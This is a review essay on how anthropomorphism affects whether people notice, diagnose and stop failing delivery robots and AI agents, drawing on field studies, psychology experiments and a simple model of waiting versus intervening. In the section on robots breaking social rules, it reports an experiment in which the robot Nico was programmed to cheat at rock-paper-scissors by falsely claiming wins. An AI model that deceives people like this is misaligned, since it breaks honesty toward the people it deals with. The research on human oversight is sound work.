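# Anthropomorphism and the human monitoring of failing robots and AI agents

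## What does it take to notice and stop a failing machine?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as effort, intention or feeling, to nonhuman things. People anthropomorphise pets, storms, cars that will not start, and robots. A delivery robot that repeatedly rolls against a kerb and backs off looks to many people as if it is trying to get up. That impression may matter in practice, because the person who has it may also be the only one close enough to push the robot over the kerb, switch it off or telephone its operator. Anthropomorphism may also matter for software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps using tools. The relevant research comes mainly from the study of human-robot interaction and from older work on how people monitor automation, and very little of it directly tests how anthropomorphism affects the monitoring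 of failing machines.

On 5 November 2021, a 34-pound delivery robot from the startup Kiwibot came to a vacuum tube that ran across a Pittsburgh pavement from a shop to a van. The robot stopped about a foot short of the tube, paused, turned round and rolled away, then did the same again. A woman waiting for the traffic light had already seen this several times through the shop window. "I think it's stuck," she told the person next to her, a researcher, and she laughed and added that someone was probably missing a delivery. The field notes in *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), a study of the city's robot pilot, don't mention her trying to help. On the same day, a construction worker saw a robot rolling towards the tube and lifted the tube before the robot reached it, letting it pass underneath.

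Intervening when a machine fails takes four steps: the watcher has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide whether to do anything, and then do it. Intervention here means any act that changes the course of a failure, such as stopping the machine, helping it, correcting it or calling someone who can. Honig and Oron-Gilad built a more detailed model along these lines. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a paper on failures of medical robots, summarises that model as a sequence from communication of the failure to perception, comprehension and then problem solving.

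The woman at the lights noticed the problem only after the machine had repeatedly turned away from an obstacle, since a single turn is ordinary driving. She correctly identified the failure, the visible departure from what the machine's makers meant it to do. But she couldn't see the fault, its technical cause, and could not have told a bad sensor reading from software that had no other routine for a blocked path. Observers in other settings have the same difficulty. In a tabletop puzzle experiment, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), researchers staged a "freeze" in which a robot paused while holding a piece. Such freezes often come from limited processing capacity or an overloaded system, neither of which an observer can see. When several Coco delivery robots clogged a Chicago pavement at the end of August 2026, a runner filmed what looked like a crowd. The company explained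 that an error had made the robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

The woman went no further than diagnosis. The researchers inferred from her tentative wording that she did not know what to do, which is plausible, but she was also waiting to cross a road and the tube was not hers. Intervention delay, the time between the first visible sign of failure and the intervention, covers all four steps, so it does not show which step was slow. Another Pittsburgh pedestrian found a robot with its front wheel caught in a verge. She spent about a minute looking from the wheels to the robot's face and back, then spoke to it softly, lifted it free and patted it on the top. She was slow to respond and treated the robot as company, but she seems to have spent the minute on diagnosis,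 and attributing the delay to her affection would require further evidence.

### Saying it, believing it and acting on it

Effort attribution is the judgement that a machine is, or is not, trying to do its task. Saying "it's trying" is only evidence of that judgement. The speaker may be using a figure of speech, as people do when they call a lock stubborn, or she may believe it. She may also act as if it were true, by cheering the robot on or giving it another chance, regardless of what she would say if asked directly. Acting this way need not involve a belief about the machine's inner life. She may be taking what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For example, a pedestrian who steps aside because the robot "wants" to pass will often predict its path correctly.

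Even the research contains loose wording. The Pittsburgh observers write that the woman at the tube understood the robot to be "attempting" a delivery, but she had said that it was stuck and could not get through. A month later, two boys found a robot stopped against a wall. One said it was stuck and the other said it was dead, and together they shoved it about two feet, although "dead", taken literally, would be a reason to stop pushing.

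Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, ask researchers to make two further distinctions. The first is between a machine's human-like design, such as a pair of eyes on a screen, and anthropomorphism, which occurs in the person looking at it. Either can occur without the other. The second is between a quick, "mindless" response to human-like cues and "mindful" anthropomorphism, in which a person who lacks a better explanation reasons deliberately from what she knows about people, and they want a separate measure for each.

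Figurative speech, belief and action also need different measures. Counting words in a transcript captures figurative speech. Ratings get closer to belief, but a rating scale can suggest a thought the person didn't already have. It is probably better to ask people to predict whether the robot will free itself in the next minute and whether a restart would help. Measuring action requires video and timing. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) analysed their interviews and video separately because what people say in an interview may not match what they did.

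Yu and colleagues coded 117 online videos and 2,067 comments beneath them for *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024). Of the comments, 87 used gendered pronouns for the robot, 73 ascribed human thoughts to it and 30 ascribed feelings. The videos showed 14 robots that could not continue alone, and passers-by helped 13 of them. These counts do not establish that people help a robot because they see it as a "little guy". The comments do not record what the helpers thought, many of the helpers were the ones filming, and a clip in which everybody ignores a stuck robot is presumably less likely to appear online.

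### Bystanders, users and supervisors

Some people are better placed than others to take the four steps. A bystander here is someone who sees the machine fail but has no assigned duty to watch it and usually no controls. A supervisor is assigned to watch the machine and has the means to stop or correct it. Users fall in between. A customer waiting for a lunch delivery, or someone who has given a software agent a task, knows what the machine is for and wants the result, and may be able to cancel the job but not repair anything. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked beside delivery robots in crowded streets, similarly distinguishes between passers-by, the restaurant staff who load the food, and the company employees who monitor and maintain the robots.

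Lee (2026) reported from Seoul, in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, that one remote operator for the delivery platform Baemin can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from an earlier limit of two or three. Operators no longer watch every robot continuously. Instead, the monitoring system detects much of what goes wrong and assigns them a task when a robot needs intervention. If the software misses a failure, it may at first be visible only to people on the pavement.

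This is one reason why a bystander's interpretation of the robot matters even though she isn't responsible for it and can't control it. She may help, walk on, or tell someone. Pittsburgh residents reported incidents with the robots by calling 9-1-1 and 3-1-1. A caller who reports that a robot is "lost" is passing on an interpretation rather than a symptom, such as "it has turned back from the same tube four times". The robots also carried a QR code that led to a city web page about the pilot, but the researchers never saw a pedestrian use it. Once the camera picture is on the screen, the supervisor is an onlooker too and can form the same impressions as anyone in the street.

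A slow response can harm people who never chose to deal with the machine. The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship delivery robots after a student in a wheelchair said one had trapped her at a kerb ramp, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*.

### The two claims

The suspicion that anthropomorphism gets in the way of a good response contains two separate claims:

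1. The delay claim: people who judge that a failing machine is trying take longer to intervene than they otherwise would.
2. The struggle claim: effort attribution turns a fault into a struggle in the watcher's account, so that she describes an effort, a refusal or a quarrel where there is a technical cause.

Bu and colleagues collected examples for the struggle claim when they put two robotic trash barrels in a New York plaza. When one barrel got stuck and the other bumped it free, a girl asked, "Are they fighting?" Another girl dropped her rubbish in, and when a technical problem delayed the barrel's response, she took the delay as a rejection. People who asked a barrel a question read its wobble on uneven ground as a yes. Hidden operators were steering both barrels by remote control, so the bump was intentional, but it was a rescue rather than a fight. The delay and the wobble are clearer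 examples because no one intended either.

None of this establishes the delay claim. A person can give a mistaken account of a machine and still act at once, or understand the fault and do nothing. Seeing a machine as trying might even make people act sooner. In *What Will It Take to Help a Stuck Robot?* (Holm, Junge and colleagues, 2022), a mobile robot signalled for help with beeps, a synthesised voice and movement. According to the summary in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, passers-by were more likely to help when the robot asked aloud and kept moving as if to get free. In Tallinn, passers-by freed delivery robots from snow, and *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites a similar argument that the robots' cuteness encourages people to help. But helping a machine is different from stopping it, and sympathy could plausibly make people quicker to help and slower to switch it off.

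Both claims can also apply to a single response. One person in the online videos saw a robot turning back and forth, assumed that she was blocking it, and said, "Hold on, let me get out of your way." She responded promptly, but she may not have been in its way.

### Other reasons for a slow response

Most slow responses to failing robots probably have nothing to do with anthropomorphism. The best evidence comes from *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), in which Yu, Wang and colleagues staged a stuck delivery robot on a Sydney campus for 15.5 hours. Their traffic estimates imply that people passed it about 13,000 times, and they recorded 29 instances of help.

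Inattention explains much of the difference, since most passers-by never noticed the robot. Supervisors face a related problem called automation complacency, in which they check an automated system too little because they assume it is working. An experimenter can separate inattention from effort attribution by recording where people look and measuring response time from their first glance at the machine. If a delay disappears when measured this way, it was caused by a failure to notice.

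Yu and colleagues also interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and left. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but did not help. Five of them regarded it as someone else's property, and three felt unqualified and thought professionals should handle it. In Pittsburgh a mother told her child, "Don't touch it, it's not ours." An easy way to test whether uncertainty about permission holds people back is to put a sign on half of the robots inviting people to push, and change nothing else. If the delay disappears for the robots with signs, that uncertainty was the obstacle.

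Diffusion of responsibility is the classic explanation of why onlookers fail to act. The more people who could act, the less each feels obliged to. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Before the voice broke off, 85 per cent of those who believed they were the only listener reported it, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. Robots do not obviously produce this bystander effect. Groups accounted for 17 of the 29 instances of help in Sydney, and others who had hesitated sometimes joined in when they saw a group at the robot. But without knowing how many passers-by were in groups, we cannot tell whether people in company helped more or less often. A study could test diffusion against effort attribution by comparing lone watchers with watchers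 who believe that others can see the same failure. Diffusion predicts no delay in lone watchers, whereas effort attribution should slow them too.

On the street, it is harder to tell whether people fail to stop a robot because they fear injury or because they lack a stop control, since stopping a robot there often means taking hold of it. One Pittsburgh woman used only the toe of her boot to move a robot whose screen read "HELP ME", then jumped away. The researchers thought the robots' siren could sound like a warning to keep back. Giving every watcher a remote stop button would remove both obstacles. To isolate fear, an experiment could keep the movement the same and vary the machine's weight or the sharpness of its parts. Remote supervisors already have a stop button and no injury to fear, so if they still delay, the delay needs another explanation.

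The most awkward rival explanation for a delay in stepping in is that the person is waiting sensibly. Machines often return to normal operation without human help (self-recovery), and a person who allows for that is not making an error. Baemin's robots cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without intervention, but this figure describes all their driving. A watcher needs to know the chance of recovery once a robot has visibly halted, which may be much lower. Someone who is waiting sensibly should give up sooner on a machine that has never recovered from such a halt, so an experimenter can test this explanation by varying the recovery rate and telling the watchers what it is.

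Signs of effort and signs of recovery overlap. If a failing robot's wheels keep turning, it still has power and its controller is still sending commands. That is a reason to wait, as well as a reason to describe the robot as trying. A fair test would show everyone the same footage, but describe the movement to half of them as trying and to the rest as a repeating command. It would then record how long each person waits and ask them for the odds of recovery. If those who hear "trying" wait longer and give better odds, the description is affecting how long they wait by raising their expectations. If they wait longer but give the same odds, the cause is more likely to be something like sympathy or courtesy.

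## Why does a malfunctioning machine look as if it is trying?

People see effort in things much simpler than a delivery robot. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They animated the shapes by moving cardboard cut-outs slightly between exposures. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, usually people and in two cases birds. The other woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

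Part of the film resembles a robot stuck at a kerb. The large triangle is inside the rectangle and fails to open the door. All 33 women wrote that it was trying to get out. When the triangle later returns to the rectangle, one of them described it as a man "so blinded by rage and frustration" that he couldn't open his own door, so he butted it open.

In Heider and Simmel's analysis, viewers assign each movement to a source and also give that source a motive. The door moved only when a shape was touching it, whereas the shapes also moved alone, so everyone saw the shapes pushing the door rather than the reverse. Viewers have to infer the motive from the surroundings, because the movement alone does not determine it. When the disc entered the house during a fight between the triangles, 11 of the 14 women who gave a cause wrote that it was hiding or running for shelter, and two wrote that the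 large triangle had pushed it in. A delivery robot fits this analysis well because it moves without a visible push, and anyone who knows that it is carrying somebody's lunch can easily give it a motive.

The experimenters also showed the film backwards to 44 other women and told them to treat the shapes as people. All but two managed it, but their stories varied much more. In different stories, the large triangle was a prisoner, a father in a quarrel over a child, and a stubborn landlord showing his house to possible tenants. The impression that something is acting on purpose seems more stable than any particular idea of its purpose.

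Heider and Simmel's film is limited evidence about malfunctions, because they arranged the movements to suggest a quarrel and nothing in the film was broken. The women who watched it were telling a story, which is closer to figurative speech than to belief, and presumably none of them believed that cardboard could be angry.

### Unpredictable machines

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors that make people more or less likely to anthropomorphise. One is how readily the thing brings knowledge about people to mind, for instance because it has a face. Another is the desire for company. The third, which they call effectance motivation, is the desire to understand, predict and control what is going on. A malfunction should stir up this desire. Epley gave an example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. If a car starts, the driver has nothing to explain,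 but if it doesn't, "then you give it a mind".

The motives may also affect which aspects of a mind people attend to. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, predicted that people who want to be effective would attend to agency, the capacity to plan and intend, and that people who want company would attend to feelings. If this prediction is right, a pedestrian working out where a robot will go next should be more likely to call it determined than sad.

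In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the effectance idea in six studies. Only the first was about real malfunctions. Two groups of students, 49 in one and 63 in the other, marked a line to show how often they had problems with their computer or its software. In the first group, the frequency of problems correlated at 0.52 with how far the students thought the computer appeared to have a mind of its own. In the second, it correlated at 0.34 with how far they thought the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires. Both correlations are sizeable, but they don't show that the malfunctions caused the impressions. Someone who knows little about computers might have more trouble with them and also be quicker to talk about them as if they were people.

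The next four studies were experiments. In one, people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, half of them in a predictable version and half in an unpredictable one. Clocky, for example, is an alarm clock on wheels that either runs away or jumps on its owner when she presses snooze. She can program which it does in the predictable version, but not in the unpredictable one. The researchers told participants to take the questions about minds, intentions and emotions literally. They then repeated the procedure with people in a brain scanner, who rated only whether each gadget had a mind of its own.

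Visitors to a Chicago museum took part in the third experiment, in which they put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of the robot Asimo. The answers came in random order. For some visitors they split evenly between yes and no, and for others they went the same way eight times out of ten. In the fourth, participants watched clips of a robot that stopped before the end of an action, including one where it attempted to switch on a broken vacuum cleaner. Half of them had to guess what would happen next, for a dollar per correct guess. The average ratings of mind were as follows, with 1 meaning "not at all":

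| Experiment | People | Scale | Comparison condition | Unpredictable machine, or reward for predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget descriptions | 32 | 1 to 7 | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Gadgets, in the scanner | 23 | 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Asimo's answers | 55 | 1 to 5 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 1.87 |
| Predicting a robot | 63 | 1 to 7 | 1.65 | 2.20 |

All four differences go the way the theory predicts, but all the ratings are low. People saw almost no mind in the predictable machines and slightly more in the unpredictable ones, which is far from believing that an alarm clock has intentions. Some of the results are also weaker than the table suggests. Ratings of the even-handed Asimo did not differ significantly from ratings of the one that mostly answered yes. In the prediction experiment, the people playing for money also rated the robot somewhat higher on other qualities, such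 as efficiency, and the analysis did not show that the effect was specific to mental qualities. The gadget descriptions give the clearest result. Participants saw more mind in the unpredictable gadgets even though they found them less attractive and less efficient, so fondness can't explain the difference.

The brain scans are relevant to whether participants meant this literally. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that people use when they think about other minds. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that this area is also involved in processing rewards and surprises. They found that its activity was linked to activity in other regions associated with thinking about minds, which supports their interpretation. Still, inferring what the participants believed from this activity seems a stretch.

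Their last study tested the reverse, whether anthropomorphism makes a thing seem easier to understand. Forty-two people watched clips of a puppy, a sociable robot called Kismet, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers told them to treat two of these as if they were human and to describe the other two as a strict behaviourist would. Participants felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better, by about a quarter of a unit on a standardised scale. The study measured only their confidence, not the accuracy of their predictions. Someone who decides that a robot is trying to get round an obstacle may therefore feel that they know what it will do next even when they don't.

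These experiments are difficult to apply to stuck robots because being unpredictable is different from being broken. The unpredictable Clocky is working as its designers intended, whereas the robot in Pittsburgh that kept turning back from a vacuum tube was failing, and by the fourth time its behaviour was very easy to predict. If people credit machines with minds to cope with unpredictability, a failure that repeats exactly should look less purposeful the longer it goes on.

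### Wrong notes and endless loops

In *Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2021), participants played a melody with iCub, a humanoid robot programmed to make an error in 60 per cent of the repetitions. For half of the participants, iCub made an error that a human pianist might make, pressing a wrong key and so changing one element of the melody. For the other half, it made a mechanical error, breaking off and moving back and forth between two keys in an apparently endless loop. Before and after the task, everyone took the InStance Test, which measures how likely a person is to treat the robot as an intentional agent. The mechanical error reduced that likelihood.

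This suggests that not every malfunction looks purposeful. The looping robot kept repeating its movements, yet people became less inclined to explain it in terms of a mind. The result also fits the remark by the woman in Pittsburgh that her robot was stuck.

However, the InStance Test has no question about what the robot was doing during the loop. A participant could have thought at the time that iCub was struggling to find the next note, and later concluded that it was only a machine. To learn what participants thought during the loop, the researchers would have had to stop the task mid-loop and ask them.

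One plausible reason the triangle at the door looked as if it was trying, while iCub's loop made it look like a machine, is that viewers could see what was in the triangle's way. A closed door explains why the movement fails and implies a goal on the other side. Nothing was blocking iCub, so its repetition had no visible point. If this is right, repeated attempts suggest effort mainly when there is an obstacle. An easy experiment could test whether, as this explanation predicts, a robot rolling against a kerb looks more determined than the same robot making the same movements on an empty pavement.

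Changing approach probably gives a stronger impression of trying than repeating the same action. The triangle that fails to open a door and then rams the wall appears to have noticed that it failed and thought of something else. A robot will look much the same if its software runs a second routine when the first one fails, such as backing up and turning before going forward again, even though its programmers chose the sequence in advance.

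Pauses are more ambiguous. One of Heider and Simmel's viewers wrote that the disc "hesitates" before it goes into the house, though she had only seen a shape move and stop. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) made use of this ambiguity in a packing task, where a robot holding a pair of earbuds stopped for seven seconds between two boxes. The researchers counted this as an error but expected that some participants would not. A person who stops between two boxes is usually making up her mind, and it would be natural to see the robot that way, but the experiment was designed to detect errors from people's faces and did not set out to record such interpretations.

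Sad or angry displays are the most direct cue, and designers can add them deliberately, as with the facial expressions of a grocery-packing robot. Gena, Manini and colleagues had the small humanoid robot NAO act as if it feared losing its memory through a malfunction. Participants felt empathy for it and rated its emotional intelligence higher. But seeing emotion in a robot is different from seeing effort, since a robot with a sad face might be struggling or might have given up. In Heider and Simmel's film, people inferred the emotion from the action. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 women why the large triangle broke the house, and 34 replied that it was angry and thwarted because the other two shapes had escaped. The women had been told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers show how readily anger comes to mind as an explanation once someone has accepted that premise.

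A failure can also look like a lack of effort, as when a robot seems careless with an object it could easily have held. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, studied how people judge such a robot compared with one that seems unable to do the task.

### Machines that break social rules

Some of the clearest cases of people explaining a robot's behaviour by its intentions involve no malfunction. In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart and colleagues had a humanoid robot called Nico play rock-paper-scissors. According to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, each game had 20 rounds, and Nico either played normally throughout or cheated in three. In one cheating condition, Nico announced that it had won rounds it had lost. In the other, it changed its hand gesture after seeing the other player's choice. Participants in both cheating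 conditions rated the game as less fair and less honest, and they attributed more of a mental life to the robot.

When a robot announces the wrong result of a game in its own favour, it says what a human cheat would say, although the cause could easily be a fault in how it keeps score. An overheating motor does not resemble human behaviour in this way.

The offence doesn't have to be selfish. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) studied suspiciously generous offers. Its 664 participants read about driving through an unfamiliar area, where someone or something calls out that there is a free parking spot. In half of the scenarios, the speaker also offers to pay them $10 to park there. The accompanying picture showed a human or one of five robots, ranging from the tabletop device Jibo to Geminoid, an android built to look like a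 particular man. Participants then explained in their own words why the offer had been made.

People mentioned intentions, beliefs or desires more often when explaining robots' offers that included an extra $10, and programming, malfunction or the robot simply doing its job more often when the offer was plain. Someone offered money to park has reason to wonder what the catch is, and "it was programmed to help drivers" doesn't explain why they were offered money.

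On a rating scale, however, the generous offer had the opposite effect. Average intentionality scores across the robots and the human fell from 4.44 to 4.14 out of 7. The two results are compatible because the scale combines "intentional" with "rational", "intelligent" and "self-reliant". People may well suspect an agent of having a hidden motive and also think it less rational for making such an odd offer. A researcher who had used only the ratings would have concluded that breaking a norm makes robots seem less like they have minds. The coding of the explanations also matters, because Lebrun and colleagues classed any reference to programming as mechanical, whereas some earlier researchers had counted it as a reference to intention.

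Written scenarios may also exaggerate these effects. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that a robot's behaviour and how it was introduced influenced how much mind people perceived in virtual settings, but not in real-world ones. But in earlier work that the parking study builds on, people were about equally suspicious of a physically present NAO robot and a picture of it.

A malfunction can look intentional when it happens to break a social rule. A robot that stalls in an empty car park is merely stuck, but one that stalls across a kerb ramp also blocks somebody's path, which is rude. The girl in New York who took a trash barrel's delayed response as a rejection was reacting to a technical problem that resembled a snub. So the same fault could look mechanical or intentional depending on where it occurs and whom it inconveniences, even if the robot's movements are identical.

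### Does the robot's appearance matter?

Ciardo and colleagues varied the error but kept the robot the same. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) wrote in *Exploring the Influence of Human-Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors* that no study had yet directly compared a human-like robot with a mechanical-looking one making the same error. They expect people to see the error as more deliberate when the robot looks human, and to be more likely to explain it in terms of design or accident when the robot looks mechanical.

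The nearest evidence gives this reasonable guess little support. The parking study, published the year after, comes close to the comparison they wanted, but it used an odd offer instead of an error. People gave far more mentalistic explanations for the human's behavior than for any robot's. But the number did not differ among the five robots, even between an android that could pass for a man at a glance and a device with hardly any human features.

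Zerka (2023), in *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, had already asked people to judge ambiguous accidental acts by humans and by robots with few or many human-like features. They were at least as inclined to see intention behind the robots' acts as behind the humans'. Zerka suggests that this is because people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine. If so, "it did that on purpose" may mean only that somebody programmed the act, which is very different from seeing the robot as struggling. Researchers who ask whether a robot's error was intentional will face this ambiguity, and would do better to ask whose intention it was.

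An experiment in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, 2019) gives little evidence about whether a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot seems to have more of a mind. Ninety-nine students watched a video of either a NAO, which is humanoid, or a taller, non-humanoid robot holding the same conversation with a student, without any errors. They gave more "humanlike behavioural traits" to the non-humanoid robot, but these traits were words such as "agile", "muscular" and "energetic", so the students may simply have found the bigger robot more physically impressive. They also ranked these words in a single list with words such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic", so one group of words could rank higher only if the other ranked lower.

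A direct test would need two robots with different bodies that make the same movements and fail in the same way at the same moment. It should also include both of iCub's errors, the wrong note and the endless loop. A human-like body might well make a wrong note look like a slip or a prank, since people play wrong notes, but have no effect on how people see an endless loop.

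## Do people wait longer to stop a machine that seems to be trying?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when it stops being worthwhile to wait for a failing machine to recover, and how believing that the machine is trying could make people wait longer.

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped in a hospital doorway, and a supervisor can end the failure at any moment by pressing a button. Let *h* be the chance per second that the robot recovers on its own, *c* the loss from intervening (her time, the restart and the abandoned delivery), and *d* the damage per second while the doorway stays blocked. Waiting one more second gives her a chance *h* of avoiding *c* but adds damage *d*, so waiting is worthwhile only while *h* × *c* exceeds *d*.

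If *c* is 10 and *d* is 0.5, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of recovery is above 0.05 per second. If the chance is really 0.02, each second of waiting saves 0.2 units on average and loses 0.5, so she should press the button at once. But suppose the robot seems to her to be trying to get through, and this leads her to believe the chance is 0.06. She now expects each second to save 0.6 units, so she waits.

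If she waits 30 seconds before intervening, the chance that the robot is still stuck at that point is *e* to the power of −0.6, or about 0.55. On average it blocks the doorway for 22.6 of the 30 seconds, a loss of 11.3 units. The 0.55 chance that she still has to intervene, and lose another 10 units, adds 5.5. Her expected loss is about 16.8 units, compared with 10 for pressing the button immediately, so waiting loses her about 6.8 more units on average. Based on her own estimate of *h*, she expected waiting to save her 1.4 units.

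Effort attribution could also work through *c*. Suppose she knows that *h* is 0.02 but hates to cut the robot off mid-struggle, and this reluctance adds 20 units to *c*, bringing it to 30. Then *h* × *c* is 0.6, and she waits even though she has the odds right. Since *h* never changes in this model, she will keep waiting until the robot frees itself, which takes 50 seconds and does 25 units of damage on average. It's debatable whether this is an error, because her discomfort is a real harm to her, but the people who can't get through the door don't share it.

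In practice, a sensible watcher would revise her estimate of *h* as time passed. If she starts out 80 per cent sure that it is 0.06 and otherwise thinks it is 0.02, she should give up after about seven seconds, because each second without a recovery makes 0.02 more likely. Effort attribution might interfere with this revision too, since someone who takes every failed attempt as a sign of determination may become more hopeful when she should become less hopeful.

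### Staying in a dull game

The most direct evidence that a robot's apparent effort can make people wait longer before stopping comes from a computer game in which a player and a partner steer the same snake towards apples, the player moving it left and right and the partner up and down. The apples appear more and more slowly, collecting them earns no reward, and the player presses a key to end each round when she wants to stop.

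Székely, Powell and colleagues (2019), in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, told 26 people that they were playing a game over the internet with iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa. The participants watched two videos of iCub practising, but their partner was actually a simple program. Before each round, iCub supposedly had to unlock the game by solving a captcha, which had three characters when easy and 12 when hard. Participants kept playing for an average of 83.5 seconds after a hard captcha and 74.0 seconds after an easy one, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention (Cohen's *d* = 0.54). The effect was about as strong in the second half of the session as in the first, although people were ending rounds sooner by then.

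The researchers attribute the difference to a sense of commitment, a motivation to keep contributing to a shared activity because the partner seems to value it and may be relying on you. A person can feel this without believing she has any obligation. In the model, it would be part of the supervisor's reluctance to press the button, since it makes stopping harder without changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

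The same game had already produced this effect between people. *Investing in Commitment* (Székely and Michael, 2018) reports three experiments with 26 participants each. In one, participants believed their partner was a person they had just met in the waiting area. In another, the researchers truthfully told them it was an algorithm. In the last, participants solved the captchas themselves, which tested whether people simply don't want to waste effort already spent.

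| Who solved the captcha | Seconds played after a hard one | Seconds played after an easy one | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, supposedly | 85.5 | 78.3 | 0.48 |
| An algorithm | 99.1 | 98.1 | 0.10 |
| The participant | 82.7 | 85.3 | 0.11, in the opposite direction |
| The robot iCub, supposedly | 83.5 | 74.0 | 0.54 |

The differences in the algorithm experiment and in the one where participants solved the captchas are small enough to be chance. If people give extra time to a robot that has worked hard but not to an algorithm that has done the same, their beliefs about the machine affect how long they wait. The delay claim depends on something like this.

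However, the people who knew they were playing with an algorithm stayed longest, at nearly 100 seconds after both kinds of captcha. Individuals differed widely, so this may be due to who happened to take part, but the results show no sign that people lose patience sooner when they know their partner is a program. The robot and algorithm experiments also used different people in different countries. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the gap between the two effects close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so any conclusion that depends on this gap has weak support. It is also unclear whether a software agent is more like the robot or the algorithm, since it has no body but can write about its difficulties as a person would.

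The conditions in these experiments were very different from those of a stuck robot. Participants were putting up with boredom, not a malfunction. The program steering the snake occasionally made mistakes, such as turning the wrong way, but it did so after both easy and hard captchas. The robot's effort had also succeeded by the time the round began, whereas a robot spinning its wheels against a kerb has achieved nothing. And a longer round took only a little more of the participants' time. It might be easy to feel committed to a partner when *d* is close to zero and much harder when the partner is blocking a fire exit.

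Apparent effort also always came with a longer wait. The animation of iCub solving a captcha lasted 16 to 20 seconds for a hard one and 4 to 8 seconds for an easy one, so the rounds that people played for longer also followed longer waits. The algorithm experiment suggests that the wait alone doesn't produce the effect, because its participants also sat through the longer animations. But waiting for a robot may feel different from waiting for a program. A better experiment would have iCub take 20 seconds on both kinds of captcha and tell participants that a poor connection caused the delay on the easy ones. If people still played longer after the hard captchas, apparent effort would be the likely cause.

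The analysis also left out six people who played for so long that they didn't finish enough rounds within the hour. The researchers set this reasonable rule in advance, but it means the figures exclude some of the most patient participants.

### Sharing a job with a robot

Diffusion of responsibility might also delay people when the other party is a robot. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) studied this with a balloon that swelled on a screen towards a pin. Thirty participants could stop it by tapping a cube. They lost up to 60 points if they stopped it early, as little as one if they stopped it late, and between 80 and 100 if it burst. They played half of the trials alone and half opposite Cozmo, a small toy robot with its own cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon, the participant lost nothing.

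After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost. When they had stopped the balloon themselves, Cozmo's presence slightly weakened their feeling of control, with an average rating of 6.23 in the trials they shared with the robot and 6.50 in those they played alone. But it didn't measurably delay them, as there was no significant difference in the size of the balloon when they stopped it.

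The researchers then recruited 30 other people and replaced the robot with two air pumps. One pump supposedly worked properly, and the other was faulty and sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, saving all the participant's points, as Cozmo had.

| Situation | Felt control | Balloon size when stopped | Balloons that burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing alone | 6.50 | 3.26 | 20.8% |
| Playing with Cozmo | 6.23 | 3.22 | 14.3% |
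| Working pump | 5.82 | 2.84 | 10.9% |
| Faulty pump | 5.72 | 2.61 | 5.7% |

With the faulty pump, people stopped the balloon earlier and felt about as much control as with the working one. It may be premature to conclude from this that people rush to deal with a broken object but give a robot time to act, although that would fit the delay claim.

Even if it were true, the people waiting for Cozmo might have been behaving sensibly. Up to a limit, they lost fewer points by stopping later, and there was a good chance that Cozmo would step in without their losing any. In most real failures, by contrast, the damage grows with time.

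The comparison between the robot and the pump is also weak because it runs across two separate experiments. People in the pump experiment stopped the balloon earlier even when the pump worked, so the whole set-up seems to have made them cautious. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that calling one pump faulty may have made everything look unreliable. The pump participants also pressed a space bar instead of tapping a cube, and the pump inflated the balloon, whereas Cozmo was a fellow player. Felt control dropped significantly in one experiment and not in the other, but that doesn't establish that robots and pumps have different effects, which would require the same people to face both.

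Another problem is that the average balloon size includes only balloons that participants stopped themselves. The researchers programmed Cozmo to tap its cube in 60 per cent of the shared trials if the participant had not acted by the time the inflation was nine-tenths complete. Cozmo tapped first in 31 per cent of shared trials, and the average leaves out all of these, although the participant was still waiting when Cozmo acted.

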